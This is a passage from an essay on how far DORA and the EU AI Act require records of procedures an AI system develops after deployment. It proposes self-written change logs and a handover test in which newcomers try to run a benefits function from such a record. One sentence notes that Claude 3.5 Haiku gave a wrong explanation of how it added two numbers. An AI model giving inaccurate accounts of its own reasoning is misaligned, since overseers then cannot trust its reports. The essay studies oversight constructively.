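| What has changed since it started work | Planned changes and those the developer makes | Not required in this form |
| A way to recognise good work | Accuracy measures and test reports | Performance targets in the contract |
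| Time to learn while the system still runs | Not required | A transition period |
| Evidence that somebody else can take over | Not required | A tested exit plan |

DORA allows a firm to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. A bank could therefore comply by replacing one AI system with another, without any of its employees learning the work. The exit duties also don't cover a system the bank built and runs itself.

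Neither law clearly covers procedures that a system develops after deployment. The AI Act's definition of AI, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but Annex IV mentions only changes that the developer planned in advance or made itself. If the benefits system's own notes lead it to start holding certain claims for nine days, the developer neither planned nor made that change. A strict regulator might argue that the duty to keep the documentation up to date covers it. Even then, someone could truthfully describe the system's general logic as learning from past results without mentioning the nine days.

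DORA does not require a record of such procedures either, but a realistic exit test might show that one was missing. If the replacement made more mistakes than the old system, the firm would have a reason to investigate what the old system had been doing.

An AI system can write a more useful record itself. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that improves a coding model's harness, the instructions and tools around the model. For every change, the agent records the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause, the fix, and a prediction of what will improve and what might get worse. The agent keeps or reverses the change depending on the next round of results. It cannot alter the model's settings or the software that checks the results, so all its improvements are in files that people can open.

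In the benefits office, such an entry might record that the system holds certain claims for nine days because it had often decided them before a hospital's weekly report arrived. The entry would weaken premise 2 and, because it gives a reason, partly answer Naur's objection to relying on documents.

The stated reason might still be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers. A failed prediction would count against the reason, but a change can work for some other reason, so a successful prediction would not prove it. The method also misses anything the system learns by changing its weights. To avoid this, an office could keep the weights fixed while the system is in service and let it learn only through files. That might make the system less accurate, and the office would have to measure by how much.

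Suppliers may resist because a customer with a full record of how the system works could more easily switch suppliers. They could also fairly complain about paying for documents nobody reads. The AI Act already lets smaller companies provide a simplified version of the documentation it requires. A log that the system writes as it works should cost less than a manual that engineers write afterwards, and a large customer could require one in its contract. But nobody would know whether people could use the log until someone tried.

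### Testing the record on newcomers

In a handover test, people who have never run the function try to run it using only the record, and independent reviewers score the results. This would settle whether the record is adequate, and would therefore test premise 2.

The benefits office might recruit 20 people who know the relevant law but have never decided a claim. Ten would receive the record, and the other ten would receive only the law and the old manual. Neither group could ask the AI system or its operators any questions. All 20 people would decide the same 100 past claims. Experienced reviewers would then score their decisions without knowing what the system had decided or who was in which group.

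The claims should include some rare illnesses, and some should come with a change in the rules, such as a new deadline for payslips. A recruit who had only memorised the procedure would probably get those wrong. The office should also time the work.

Suppose the recruits with the record get 4% of their decisions wrong and the others get 8% wrong. The record then contains something useful that people can apply, which weakens premises 2 and 4. If both groups get 8% wrong, the record has not improved accuracy. But if 8% is acceptable, people can do the work without the record, and premise 5 is false. If both groups get 30% wrong, the office is not ready to take the work back.

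Each group would make 1,000 decisions, enough to measure an 8% error rate to within about two percentage points if the recruits are similarly able. At ten claims a day, the test would take 200 working days in total, less than one officer's working year, but the office would also have to pay the reviewers.

It is unclear whether anyone has done this for an AI-run function. The lessons on retinal photographs and the network game come close, because people had to use what they had learned without the machine's help, but nobody in either study took over a working service. DORA's exit tests concern working services, but a firm can pass them by moving to another supplier.

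The test is harsher than a real handover, in which the new staff would probably have help from someone with experience. The result is still a useful estimate of how well the office would manage without that help. The office could then repeat the test with a veteran officer available to answer questions, and the difference between the two results would show how much it stands to lose when she retires.

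The test is too easy in one respect, because having twenty recruits work through old claims cannot show whether the office could handle 10,000 new ones a day. At NATS, staff who knew how to do the work manually were still far too slow. The office would need to estimate separately how many people, desks and computers it could provide, and occasionally rehearse for a full day to check that estimate.

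A company also has a reason not to run the test, because a failure would be written evidence that it cannot do without its supplier. Voluntary tests would probably be most common, then, among organisations that expect to pass. A regulator could require every firm that uses AI for an important function to run the test, much as DORA requires tested exit plans. No firm would then gain an advantage by avoiding it.

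The result would also go out of date if the system kept changing its methods. An office that could not run the full test every year could run the system on a fixed set of old claims each month, and repeat the full test when the system's decisions on those claims changed noticeably.
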